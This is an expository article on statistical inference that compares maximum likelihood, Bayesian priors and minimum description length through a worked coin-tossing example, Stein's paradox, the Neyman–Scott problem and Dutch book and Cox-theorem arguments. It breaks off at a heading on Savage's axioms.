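# Maximum likelihood, Bayesian priors and minimum description length: how three principles of inference compare

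## Models, likelihoods, priors and code lengths

Maximum likelihood, Bayesian inference and minimum description length are three principles of statistical inference, which means drawing conclusions from data about whatever produced them. Maximum likelihood means choosing the explanation under which the data were most probable. Bayesian inference means assigning a probability to each explanation and revising those probabilities using the data. Minimum description length, or MDL, means choosing the explanation that allows the shortest complete record of the data. All three use probability distributions, and a small data set is enough to introduce the terms they share. Someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails, in the order H H T H H H H T H H T H.

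### Model and likelihood

A model is a family of probability distributions that might describe the data, and a parameter is a quantity whose value picks out one member of the family. The usual model for a coin, the Bernoulli model, treats the tosses as independent and gives each the same probability θ of heads, where the parameter θ can be any number from 0 to 1. A rival model might contain only the distribution for a fair coin, with θ = 0.5. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, R. A. Fisher (1922) distinguished specification, which is choosing a model, from estimation, which is calculating parameter values from a sample. He left specification to the experience of the practical statistician and offered maximum likelihood as a general method of estimation.

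If the chance of heads is θ, the probability of the exact sequence above is

p(data | θ) = θ⁹(1 − θ)³,

because the probabilities of independent tosses multiply. As a function of θ, for fixed data, this expression is the likelihood. At θ = 0.5 it equals 1/4096, or about 0.00024. To find its highest point one takes the logarithm, 9 log θ + 3 log(1 − θ), and sets the slope 9/θ − 3/(1 − θ) to zero, which gives θ = 0.75. The likelihood there is about 0.00117. The maximum likelihood estimate is thus 0.75, the observed frequency of heads.

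The likelihood is not a probability distribution over θ, because the area under the curve θ⁹(1 − θ)³ is 1/2860 rather than 1. Fisher introduced the separate word because he had come to think "probability" was wrong for this use. Only ratios of likelihoods are meaningful. For example, a coin with θ = 0.75 would produce this sequence 4.8 times as often as a fair coin. Recording only the number of heads, and not their order, multiplies every likelihood by 220, the number of ways to arrange 9 heads among 12 tosses, so the ratio stays at 4.8.

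### Prior, posterior and marginal likelihood

A prior is a probability distribution over the parameter before the data come in, and the posterior is the distribution after them. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / p(data).

Suppose the prior is uniform, so all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally probable. The numerator is then the likelihood, and dividing by p(data) = 1/2860 scales it to an area of 1. The posterior density is 2860 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. It peaks at 0.75, its mean is 10/14, or about 0.71, and 95% of its area lies above 0.5.

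Fisher would not have accepted this result as a statement about the coin. He took probability to be a ratio of frequencies, and wrote that "we can know nothing whatever" about the frequencies of different values of θ. Bayesians use probability more broadly. Helland, Hjort and Taraldsen (2026), in *Philosophical Foundations of Statistics*, describe the posterior as an update of a prior state of knowledge.

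The denominator p(data) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a whole model gives the data when one averages the likelihood over the prior:

p(data) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ.

Bayesian inference can compare models as well as parameter values. The biased-coin model with a uniform prior has a marginal likelihood of 1/2860, and the fair-coin model, which has no free parameter to average over, has 1/4096. Their ratio, the Bayes factor, is 1.43 in favour of the biased coin. This is much weaker than the likelihood ratio of 4.8 because the average includes values of θ that fit the tosses badly. Someone who initially thought the two models equally probable would now give the biased coin a probability of 59% and the fair coin 41%.

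### Why a code is a probability distribution

A code translates every possible outcome into a string of binary digits, or bits. A code is convenient for sending several outcomes in a row if it has the prefix property, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 for the letters a, b and c have this property, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because a reader who sees a 0 cannot yet tell whether it is a complete a or the start of a c.

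The prefix property limits how many codewords can be short. A codeword of length L reserves all the long binary strings that begin with it, which is a share 2^(−L) of the total, and no two codewords reserve the same string. The shares therefore add up to at most 1:

Σ 2^(−L(z)) ≤ 1, summing over all outcomes z.

This is the Kraft inequality. Since the shares are positive and add up to at most 1, they can serve as probabilities, with any remainder assigned to an outcome that never occurs. Conversely, for every distribution P there is a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P(z), up to rounding. Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. He ignores the rounding, which adds at most one bit to the code length of the whole data set when a single codeword covers the whole sequence. For continuous measurements,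 a probability density replaces the probability, and the code length refers to data of some fixed precision.

There are 4096 possible sequences of 12 tosses. The code for a fair coin uses 12 bits for each of them, the same as writing out the tosses directly. The code for θ = 0.75 uses 9.74 bits for the observed sequence, about 5 for twelve heads and 24 for twelve tails. To shorten the sequences with many heads, it has to lengthen those with many tails. Because a higher probability always means a shorter code length, the maximum likelihood estimate is also the value of θ whose code is shortest for these data.

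A short code length is informative only if the designer of the code had not yet seen the data, because anyone who has seen a sequence can design a code that gives it the codeword 1. If the coin is fair, the chance that a code chosen in advance saves more than k bits is less than 2^(−k), so a saving of 2 bits is weak evidence of bias and a saving of 20 bits is very strong evidence. Choosing a code does not imply a belief that the corresponding distribution produced the data. Grünwald stresses that the user of a code may have no idea what produced them.

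### Code length as the cost of prediction

Log loss is a penalty for probabilistic forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability q to what then happened pays −log₂ q bits, so a forecast of 0.5 costs 1 bit and a forecast of 0.25 costs 2. Any probability for a whole sequence splits into forecasts for the single tosses:

p(x₁, …, x₁₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x₁₂ | x₁, …, x₁₁).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the code length of the sequence equals the total log loss of predicting each toss from those before it. With a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). The predictions for the 12 tosses are as follows.

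| Toss | Outcome | Forecast probability of that outcome | Log loss (bits) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | H | 2/3 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 3 | T | 1/4 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | H | 3/5 | 0.74 | 4.32 |
| 5 | H | 4/6 | 0.58 | 4.91 |
| 6 | H | 5/7 | 0.49 | 5.39 |
| 7 | H | 6/8 | 0.42 | 5.81 |
| 8 | T | 2/9 | 2.17 | 7.98 |
| 9 | H | 7/10 | 0.51 | 8.49 |
| 10 | H | 8/11 | 0.46 | 8.95 |
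| 11 | T | 3/12 | 2.00 | 10.95 |
| 12 | H | 9/13 | 0.53 | 11.48 |

The total, 11.48 bits, is −log₂(1/2860), the code length that corresponds to the marginal likelihood. Reordering the heads and tails would change the individual entries but not the total.

KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution Q when another distribution P generates the data:

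D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

If a coin has θ = 0.75, a forecaster who always uses 0.75 has an average loss of 0.811 bits per toss. One who always uses 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. The divergence is the difference, 0.189 bits. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so no forecast does better on average than the distribution that generates the data. The divergence is not symmetric. For a fair coin and a forecaster who uses 0.75, it is 0.208 bits.

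### The three principles

Maximum likelihood: choose the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, θ̂ = arg max p(data | θ).

Bayesian inference multiplies the prior p(θ) by the likelihood p(data | θ) and rescales the product so that it adds up to 1 over all θ, which gives the posterior p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) p(θ).

The minimum description length principle selects the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(data | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(data | H) is the number of bits needed to state the data given the hypothesis.

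The three formulas look alike when written as code lengths. Minus the logarithm of the Bayesian product is −log₂ p(θ) − log₂ p(data | θ), the bits for the parameter plus the bits for the data, and maximum likelihood keeps only the second term. The 9.74 bits at θ = 0.75 are not a complete description, because a receiver needs to know θ to decode the message. Twelve tosses allow 13 possible frequencies of heads, and a code that treats these alike uses log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits to specify one. The total is then 13.44 bits, more than the 12 bits of the fair coin, while the uniform prior gives 11.48 bits, fewer than the fair coin. Whether the fair coin gives the shorter description therefore depends on the code. Modern MDL usually addresses this with normalized maximum likelihood, a single code for the whole model that minimizes the worst-case excess length.

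Bayesian inference is the oldest of the three principles. Thomas Bayes's essay dates from 1764, and Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same theorem independently in 1774 (Edwards, 1997, *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?*). In 1946, Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior for cases without useful prior knowledge. Maximum likelihood had eighteenth-century forerunners in Joseph Louis Lagrange and Daniel Bernoulli (Stigler, 2007, *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*). Fisher published the method in 1912, defined "likelihood" in 1921 and named the method maximum likelihood in 1922.

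The idea of seeking the shortest description came from the practical problem of sorting objects into classes. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements, including the description of the classes. Wallace (2003), in the talk *A Brief History of MML*, recalled that he had wanted a Bayesian analysis and David Boulton had wanted data compression. After weeks of argument, each did the mathematics alone, and they found that they had got the same result. Their method became known as minimum message length. Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978). He knew of Wallace's work, but Grünwald traces Rissanen's ideas mainly to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike and the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov.

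### What an inference is for

People ask different questions of the same data. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, writes that modern inference is about underlying mechanisms, future events and the consequences of possible actions, among other things. The statistician Richard Royall separates the questions of what to believe, how to act, and whether the data are evidence for a claim. The blog post *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) calls this division sensible "at first".

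For the coin, the Bayes factor of 1.43 slightly favours the biased-coin model over the fair one. Using only the biased-coin model, with its uniform prior, the probability of heads on the thirteenth toss is 0.71. Averaging the two models' forecasts, weighted 59% to 41%, gives 0.63. Choosing the more probable model and predicting from it therefore does not necessarily give the best forecast. Early work on description length also differed over whether to predict or to choose a model. By Wallace's account, Ray Solomonoff, who published a related theory in 1964, wanted predictions and averaged over all possible models, while Wallace wanted a theory of the data.

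What to believe about θ depends on the whole posterior, not on the likelihood alone. Deciding what to do also requires considering the stakes. A ticket that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar on heads makes money on average if the probability of heads is 0.71, but loses money if it is 0.63. Someone who cannot spare 70 cents may reasonably refuse the ticket in either case.

A model is misspecified when it does not contain the distribution that generated the data. Suppose a machine tosses the coin and always produces heads after tails. No value of θ describes this machine, because the biased-coin model assumes independent tosses. The 12 tosses are consistent with such a machine, since a head follows each of the three tails. Misspecified models are common and often useful, and Grünwald's examples include spam filters and speech recognition. However, *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald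 and Roos, 2019) reports that both Bayesian and MDL methods can perform below their best when the model is misspecified. Rissanen rejected the assumption that some distribution generates the data, so he did not ask which model is true. Grünwald keeps the imaginary case of a true distribution as a sanity check, because a method that cannot find the true distribution among the candidates should not be trusted when the candidates do not include it.

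## Maximum likelihood and where its guarantees stop

Fisher saw the purpose of statistics as the reduction of data, which meant replacing a mass of figures too large for the mind to take in with a few numbers that keep the relevant information. An estimator is a rule for calculating such a number from a sample. In his 1922 paper, Fisher judged estimators by their consistency, efficiency and sufficiency, and offered maximum likelihood as a method that would meet all three standards.

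A consistent estimator gives the correct value when applied to the whole population. Statisticians now define consistency as convergence to the correct value as the sample grows, but the two definitions agree in ordinary cases. An efficient estimator has the smallest possible error in large samples. An estimator that needs four times as many observations to reach the same precision has an efficiency of 25%. A sufficient statistic contains all the information in the sample about the parameter. For the coin, the number of heads is sufficient because, given 9 heads in 12 tosses, all 220 possible orders are equally probable whatever the value of θ.

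Consistency alone is a weak requirement. The average absolute deviation and the average squared deviation both give consistent estimates of the standard deviation of a normal distribution, but the absolute version needs 14% more observations to be as accurate. Fisher also gave an example in which the ordinary average doesn't improve with more data. Lines pass at random angles through a point one metre from a long wall, and the task is to estimate, from where they hit the wall, which spot on it is closest to the point. A few lines run almost parallel to the wall and hit it very far away, so the average of 100 hits is no more accurate than a single hit. The median of 100 hits has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about 0.16 metres, and the maximum likelihood estimate has one of about 0.14 metres.

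### The objection to inverse probability

In Fisher's time, "inverse probability" meant reasoning from data back to the probabilities of their causes, usually from a uniform prior. Fisher admitted that he had based his first argument for maximum likelihood on it. By 1922 he thought it arbitrary, because a prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. A coin can be described by its probability of heads θ or by the angle φ for which sin φ = 2θ − 1. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no reason to prefer either scale, but a uniform prior on φ gives more weight to values of θ near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior on θ does. After the 12 tosses, the posterior mean of θ is 0.71 with a uniform prior on θ and 0.73 with a uniform prior on φ. After a single toss that lands heads, the two means are 0.67 and 0.75.

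He had a similar objection to giving rival hypotheses equal prior probabilities. If someone splits hypothesis X into two versions that predict the data equally well and counts each as a hypothesis, X becomes twice as probable relative to its rival, although nothing relevant has changed. Both objections are strong against the idea that equal probabilities express ignorance, but much weaker against a prior that records real knowledge, such as the results for a thousand earlier coins from the same mint.

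The maximum likelihood estimate doesn't depend on the scale used for the parameter. The values θ = 0.75, φ = 30° and odds of 3 to 1 on heads all describe the same coin, which gives the observed sequence a probability of 0.00117. Changing the scale moves the likelihoods along the axis without changing their heights, so the same coin still has the highest likelihood. A posterior density, however, measures probability per unit of the scale, so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there and can move its peak. With the uniform prior on φ, the posterior density peaks at φ = 30° when plotted against φ, but at θ = 0.77 when plotted against θ.

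### Why large samples favour the estimate

The central guarantee concerns large samples. Suppose n independent observations come from a distribution in the model, with true parameter value θ₀. Using natural logarithms, the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = log p(x₁ | θ) + … + log p(xₙ | θ).

The slope L′ of the log-likelihood is zero at the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂. At the true value θ₀ the slope is usually not zero, but it is a sum of n independent contributions, each with mean zero. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ₀, a head contributes 1/θ₀ and a tail contributes −1/(1 − θ₀), so the mean is θ₀ · 1/θ₀ − (1 − θ₀) · 1/(1 − θ₀) = 0. The variance of one contribution is the Fisher information, I(θ₀), so by the central limit theorem the slope at θ₀ is approximately normal for large n, with mean 0 and variance nI(θ₀).

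The Fisher information also measures curvature. The second derivative of log p(x | θ) at θ₀ averages −I(θ₀), so in a large sample L″(θ₀) is close to −nI(θ₀). Close to θ₀ the slope is nearly a straight line, which gives

0 = L′(θ̂) ≈ L′(θ₀) − nI(θ₀)(θ̂ − θ₀), and so θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ L′(θ₀) / nI(θ₀).

Dividing a normal variable with variance nI(θ₀) by nI(θ₀) leaves a variance of 1/(nI(θ₀)), so the estimate is approximately normal around the truth, with variance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information in the whole sample. A sharply curved log-likelihood means that the data distinguish well between neighbouring parameter values.

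For the coin, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the estimate has a variance of about θ(1 − θ)/n. If the estimate is 0.75, the standard error is 0.125 after 12 tosses and 0.0125 after 1,200. Under mild conditions, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. Fisher believed this but wrote that he was "not satisfied as to the mathematical rigour" of any proof he could offer, and invited mathematicians to help.

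Later proofs list the conditions for these guarantees. The number of parameters must stay fixed as the data grow, so that every parameter benefits from new observations. The sample must be large enough for the approximations to hold. The model must contain the true distribution. Otherwise, the estimate generally approaches the member of the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and the variance formula fails. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, an encyclopedia entry, also lists technical conditions from the mathematician Harald Cramér, including that the set of possible outcomes must not depend on the parameter. This condition fails if measurements are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ. The maximum likelihood estimate is then the largest measurement, which is always below θ, so its error cannot be normal around zero.

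### A new parameter with every pair

Neyman and Scott (1948), in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*, studied problems in which the number of parameters grows with the data. Suppose a laboratory weighs many objects twice each on the same scale. Each object has its own unknown weight, and every weighing has a normally distributed error with the same unknown variance σ². Neyman and Scott called σ² a structural parameter, because it affects all the data, and the weights incidental parameters, because each affects only a few observations.

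Take one object with readings x₁ and x₂. The maximum likelihood estimate of its weight is the midpoint m = (x₁ + x₂)/2. The squared deviations from the midpoint add up to

(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² = (x₁ − x₂)²/2.

The difference x₁ − x₂ has mean 0 and variance 2σ², so this sum averages σ². The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance divides by the number of readings, 2, so it averages σ²/2. Weighing more objects makes the estimate more stable but leaves its average at σ²/2. With 1,000 objects and a true variance of 1, the estimate will be close to 0.50 and the usual formula will give a standard error of about 0.016, so the true variance will be about 30 standard errors away.

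The error occurs because, on average, the midpoint lies closer to the two readings than the true weight does, and this happens for every object. With n readings per object, the estimate approaches (n − 1)/n of the true variance, so ten readings reduce the shortfall to 10%. Neyman and Scott knew that dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, but they called this "beside the point" because the result is not the maximum likelihood estimate.

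Neyman and Scott also considered the reverse problem, in which several laboratories measure the same quantity, such as the velocity of a star, each with its own unknown precision. Maximum likelihood is then consistent under mild conditions but not necessarily efficient. It weights each laboratory by its apparent precision and its number of measurements, but Neyman and Scott's variance formulas imply that subtracting 2 from each number first is better. If two laboratories have the same apparent precision but made 3 and 10 measurements, their weights should be in the ratio 1 to 8 rather than 3 to 10, because precision is hard to estimate from a few measurements.

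### Larger models, small samples and spikes

One model is nested in another if the larger model contains all of its distributions. The fair coin is nested in the biased-coin model because the biased-coin model includes θ = 0.5. Since the larger model contains every distribution in the smaller one, its highest likelihood is at least as high, so maximum likelihood cannot prefer the smaller model. The following models, each nested in the next, show this for the 12 tosses.

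| Model | Free parameters | Highest likelihood | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0.00024 | 12.00 |
| Same chance of heads on every toss | 1 | 0.00117 | 9.74 |
| Chance depends on the previous toss | 3 | 0.00503 | 7.64 |
| Chance depends on the previous two tosses | 7 | 0.0346 | 4.85 |
| Any distribution over the 4,096 sequences | 4,095 | 1 | 0 |

The last model fits perfectly by giving the observed sequence a probability of 1, but it doesn't help predict other tosses, and the code lengths don't include the bits needed to state the parameters. Fitting accidental features of the data like this is called overfitting. In a large sample, each unnecessary parameter raises the maximum log-likelihood by about half a unit on average, or 0.72 bits, even when the smaller model is true. Corrections such as Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which subtracts one unit per parameter,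 are meant to offset this.

A small sample can mislead even with one parameter. If a coin lands heads on its first toss, the maximum likelihood estimate is θ = 1, which makes tails impossible, and the estimated standard error, √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n), is zero. In the sequence H H T, someone who predicts each toss from the maximum likelihood estimate would give the third outcome a probability of 0 and incur an infinite log loss. The forecaster with the uniform prior lost 2 bits on the same toss. A larger sample does not remove the problem entirely. A coin with θ = 0.75 gives 12 heads in a row about 3% of the time, and the loss would then be infinite if the next toss were tails. The expected log loss of the maximum likelihood forecast is therefore infinite after any finite number of tosses.

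In other problems the likelihood has no maximum. Suppose each measurement is equally likely to come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 or from one with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and nobody knows which. If μ equals one of the measurements and σ shrinks towards zero, the density at that measurement grows without limit, while every other measurement keeps at least half the density that the standard normal distribution gives it. Each further halving of σ roughly doubles the likelihood, so maximum likelihood favours an infinitely narrow spike on a single measurement. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the same thing can happen at any of the new measurements.

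Real measurements have limited precision, which bounds the likelihood because the probability of a rounded value cannot exceed 1. With fine rounding, however, a model with a narrow spike at one data point may still have the highest likelihood. Practitioners usually look for a local peak below the maximum, which often gives a sensible answer.

### Stein's paradox

In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that maximum likelihood can be improved on even when estimating normal means, where it had seemed safest. He considered N unknown means μ₁, …, μ_N and one measurement zᵢ of each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. The maximum likelihood estimate of each mean is its own measurement, and the expected total squared error is N. For one or two means, no estimator has a smaller expected error for some values of the means without having a larger one for others. For three or more means,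 some estimators have a smaller expected error whatever the means are.

Stein and his student Willard James published a simple one in 1961:

μ̂ᵢ = (1 − (N − 2)/S) zᵢ, where S = z₁² + … + z_N².

The formula normally shrinks every measurement towards zero by the same proportion. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, includes a short proof that this helps. For a smooth estimator, a property of the normal distribution makes the expected total squared error equal to the expected value of

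Σ(zᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² − N + 2 Σ ∂μ̂ᵢ/∂zᵢ.

For maximum likelihood the sum of squares is zero and each derivative is 1, so the expected total error is N. For the James–Stein estimator the sum of squares is (N − 2)²/S and the derivatives add up to N − (N − 2)²/S, so the expected total error is N minus the average of (N − 2)²/S. This is less than N for every set of means. If all the means are zero, it is only 2. If they are far from zero, S is large and the improvement is small.

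Stigler (1990) complained that proofs by calculation of this kind convince readers without showing why the result holds. His own explanation draws on Francis Galton's nineteenth-century work on regression. On a plot of true means against measurements, maximum likelihood uses the line where the two are equal, which is the best line for predicting measurements from true means. Estimation requires the reverse, predicting true means from measurements, and the best line for that is flatter because extreme measurements are extreme partly by luck. With only two points, both lines pass through both points, so they are the same line.

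Shrinkage lowers the expected total error even when the means are unrelated. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson repeat an example that combines baseball players' batting records and the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago in one calculation.

Efron and Morris tested whether the gain matters in practice in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975). They used the batting averages of 18 major league players after 45 at bats (official attempts to hit the ball) in the 1970 season to predict each player's average over the rest of it. They chose 45 because it was enough for a normal approximation and left most of the season to predict. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, as a hard case for the method. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 at bats on 26 April or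 3 May.

Efron and Morris converted the averages to the angular scale that Fisher had used to argue against uniform priors, because the variance on that scale is almost the same for every player. They then shrank each value 79% of the way towards the average of the 18. Maximum likelihood had a total squared error of 17.56, 3.5 times the James–Stein method's 5.01. The James–Stein estimate was closer than maximum likelihood for 15 of the 18 players. Here are some of the individual results, converted back to batting averages.

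| Player | First 45 at bats (maximum likelihood) | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

The statistician John Tukey said in 1972 that practical savings would not exceed 10%. This comparison is a clear counterexample, but also a favourable one, because professional players differ little in ability and 45 at bats leave much to luck. The early averages were therefore spread out far more than the players' real abilities. Efron and Morris acknowledged that they had contrived the baseball problem as an illustration, though they had not picked it from several attempts.

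Shrinkage reduces total error but may increase the error for unusual cases. In a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine means lay between −0.81 and 1.89 and a tenth was 4. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 but raised the error for the tenth mean from 1.08 to 2.04. One remedy is to limit how far an estimate may move from its measurement. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's estimate becomes .334 instead of .294 (the chapter calculates directly in batting averages), and shrinkage loses only about 10% of its advantage.

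Shrinkage estimates also depend on the scale used to record the data, whereas maximum likelihood estimates do not. Vassend and colleagues point out that if someone recorded Clemente's early failure rate, .600, alongside the other players' success rates, shrinkage would pull his failure rate down towards the common average. That would imply a batting average above .400, although the same theorem covers both ways of recording the data. They think whether to shrink depends partly on one's goal. Someone who cares about total error has reason to shrink, but someone who cares about each quantity separately does not.

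### Replies in defence of the principle

Likelihood can still give a good estimate of σ² from the pairs of weighings. The sum of two readings depends on the object's weight, but their difference does not. The difference is normal with mean 0 and variance 2σ², and it is independent of the sum. Maximizing the likelihood of the differences alone estimates σ² as half the average squared difference, which approaches σ² as the number of objects grows. This is an example of conditional likelihood, which takes the sums as given, and of restricted likelihood, which uses only combinations of the data that do not depend on the unwanted means. The method requires a part of the data whose distribution does not depend on the incidental parameters, and many models have none. Discarding the sums also requires a rule beyond maximizing the likelihood.

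A more general remedy is penalized likelihood, which maximizes log p(data | θ) minus a penalty that grows for implausible parameter values. For the coin, a penalty of −log θ − log(1 − θ) is equivalent to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, so a single toss that lands heads gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. In the mixture problem, a suitable penalty on small σ removes the spikes. In regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables, ridge regression and the lasso penalize large weights.

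The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* calls unmodified maximum likelihood "an inadequate and dangerous tool" for many modern applications with hundreds or thousands of parameters. Its own example is much smaller, with 442 diabetes patients and ten measurements for each. The ordinary estimate of the weight for one type of cholesterol is 477 with a standard error of 339, and a mild ridge penalty changes it to −71 with a standard error of 52. However, the penalty hardly improves the predictions, because the bias it introduces nearly cancels the gain in stability. The chapter adds that nobody has a foolproof way to choose the penalty's strength. A penalty can also be the negative logarithm of a prior, and using one then brings back the kind of prior Fisher wanted to avoid. Even the James–Stein formula can be interpreted as using a prior whose spread is estimated from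 the data.

Other defenders blame the models. This is convincing for nested models, since Fisher never meant maximum likelihood to choose the model and proposed goodness-of-fit tests to check that choice. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) extends the argument to the paired measurements, claiming that the model is ill-defined and that maximum likelihood is consistent and efficient after a simple recasting. But the original model describes an ordinary laboratory problem in which σ² has a clear meaning. Blaming the model requires a standard for good models other than whether maximum likelihood works on them. Helland and colleagues agree that some mathematically well-defined models are absurd, but they consider a complete set of common-sense rules for excluding them elusive.

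Stein's result holds even when the normal model is exactly right, so defenders of maximum likelihood cannot blame the model and instead reject the way he scores estimators. Vassend and colleagues cite the econometrician Aris Spanos, who would disqualify any biased estimator because he thinks the purpose of estimation is to find the true value, not to reduce an average loss. Vassend and colleagues reply that data are always finite, and that a biased estimate with a smaller expected error may be preferable. The large-sample guarantee does not settle this dispute, because the James–Stein and maximum likelihood estimates converge as the number of measurements of each mean grows, the means become easy to tell apart, and S increases.

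The statistician Lucien Le Cam doubted that any principle deserved such a defence. In *Maximum Likelihood* (1990), he wrote that maximum likelihood estimates "plainly misbehave" in many simple examples, and that one should study each problem for its own sake.

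## The case for using a prior at all

Many Bayesians think that non-Bayesian ways of handling uncertainty are irrational, not merely less accurate in some problems. Their arguments start from bets, degrees of plausibility, preferences between actions, and average losses.

### Betting odds and sure losses

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated a degree of belief as a price. If your degree of belief in heads is 0.5, then 50 cents is your fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. A Dutch book is a set of bets that you would accept at your own prices but that together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes both a claim and its negation to degree 0.51. They would pay $1.02 for the two tickets, exactly one of which pays a dollar, and so lose two cents either way. If the two degrees added up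 to 0.98, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from them instead. You can avoid every such loss if and only if your prices obey the rules of probability, including the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add.

Nobody disputes the mathematics, but the argument depends heavily on the meaning of "fair price". *"It from bit" and the quantum probability rule* (2013) defines it as a price at which you would buy or sell any number of tickets, in combination with fair bets on any other events. Few people would commit to that. Someone unsure about an untested coin might pay at most 40 cents for a ticket on either side and sell neither for less than 60 cents. Buying both tickets then costs 80 cents for a certain dollar, and selling both brings in $1.20, so no bookmaker can exploit this person, although no single number describes the belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek assumes a single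 price for buying and selling at first, but relaxes that assumption later. Bets on parameters raise another difficulty because nobody ever observes θ, so nobody can settle a bet on whether it exceeds 0.5.

Christensen (1996) describes the intended lesson as one about ideally rational belief, so a defender of the argument must explain why a losing set of bets reveals a fault in the beliefs behind it. In the example the fault is clear, because the person values a guaranteed dollar at $1.02 when it comes as two tickets. But coherence, which means having prices that avoid a sure loss, is a weak requirement. Someone 99% sure that the next toss will land heads and someone 99% sure of tails can both be coherent.

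### Updating on evidence

The prices in this argument are all set at the same time. Some are for conditional bets, which the parties cancel if some event E does not occur, and coherence requires the price of a conditional bet on S to be P(S and E)/P(E). But the argument does not require you to adopt that price for S once you have learned E, as *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) explains. Adopting it is called conditioning, and it is the step from prior to posterior. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) attributes the separate argument for conditioning to David Lewis.

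Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a case with a sure loss of 2 cents. Someone believes E to degree 0.2 and S, conditional on E, to degree 0.5, but plans to believe S to degree 0.6 after learning E. A bookmaker proposes three trades:

- The person pays 2 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if E is true.
- The person sells a one-dollar ticket on S for 50 cents, and the sale is void if E is false.
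- If E turns out to be true, the person buys a one-dollar ticket on S for 60 cents.

If E is false, the person loses the 2 cents. If E is true, the person gains 8 cents on the first trade and loses 10 cents on the other two, whether or not S is true.

To guarantee that the bettor loses, the bookmaker needs to know the bettor's updating plan in advance. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) credits the philosopher Bas van Fraassen with the point that someone who announces no updating strategy avoids the guaranteed loss. Someone who announces a plan to condition avoids it too. J. Dmitri Gallow (2019) writes, in an abstract listed on PhilArchive, that the proofs need non-trivial assumptions about what evidence might arrive. It is easy to list every possible result of 12 tosses, but much harder to list everything a scientist might learn.

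### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox (1946) argued for probability without mentioning bets. Suppose a number expresses how plausible a claim is, given some information. Cox required the plausibility of "not A" to depend only on that of A, and the plausibility of "A and B" to depend only on that of A and that of B given A. Let F be the function that combines the last two. With three claims, one can join the first two and then add the third, or join the last two and then add the first. Both routes must give the same answer:

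F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

If F is smooth and increasing and the equation holds for all values in an interval, some rescaling of the plausibilities turns F into multiplication. The condition on "not A" then makes the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. According to *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), Cox showed that any such system is "just probability theory in disguise".

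The weak point is the phrase "all values in an interval". A problem with finitely many outcomes supplies only finitely many combinations of x, y and z, and F can behave differently between them. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, recalls his counterexample, a finite problem in which Cox's two conditions hold but the theorem fails. One repair is to assume that the plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every possible combination, but no finite problem satisfies this assumption. Halpern calls the known sets of extra assumptions "rather strong and, arguably, not natural". Caticha (2009), in *Quantifying Rational Belief*, replies that the goal is an inductive logic that applies generally, and a rule tailored to one small problem would not. This is a good answer for someone who wants a single system for every problem, but not for someone who has only the small problem. Both sides also assume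 that one number can express plausibility, which the person with separate buying and selling prices would deny.

### Savage's axioms

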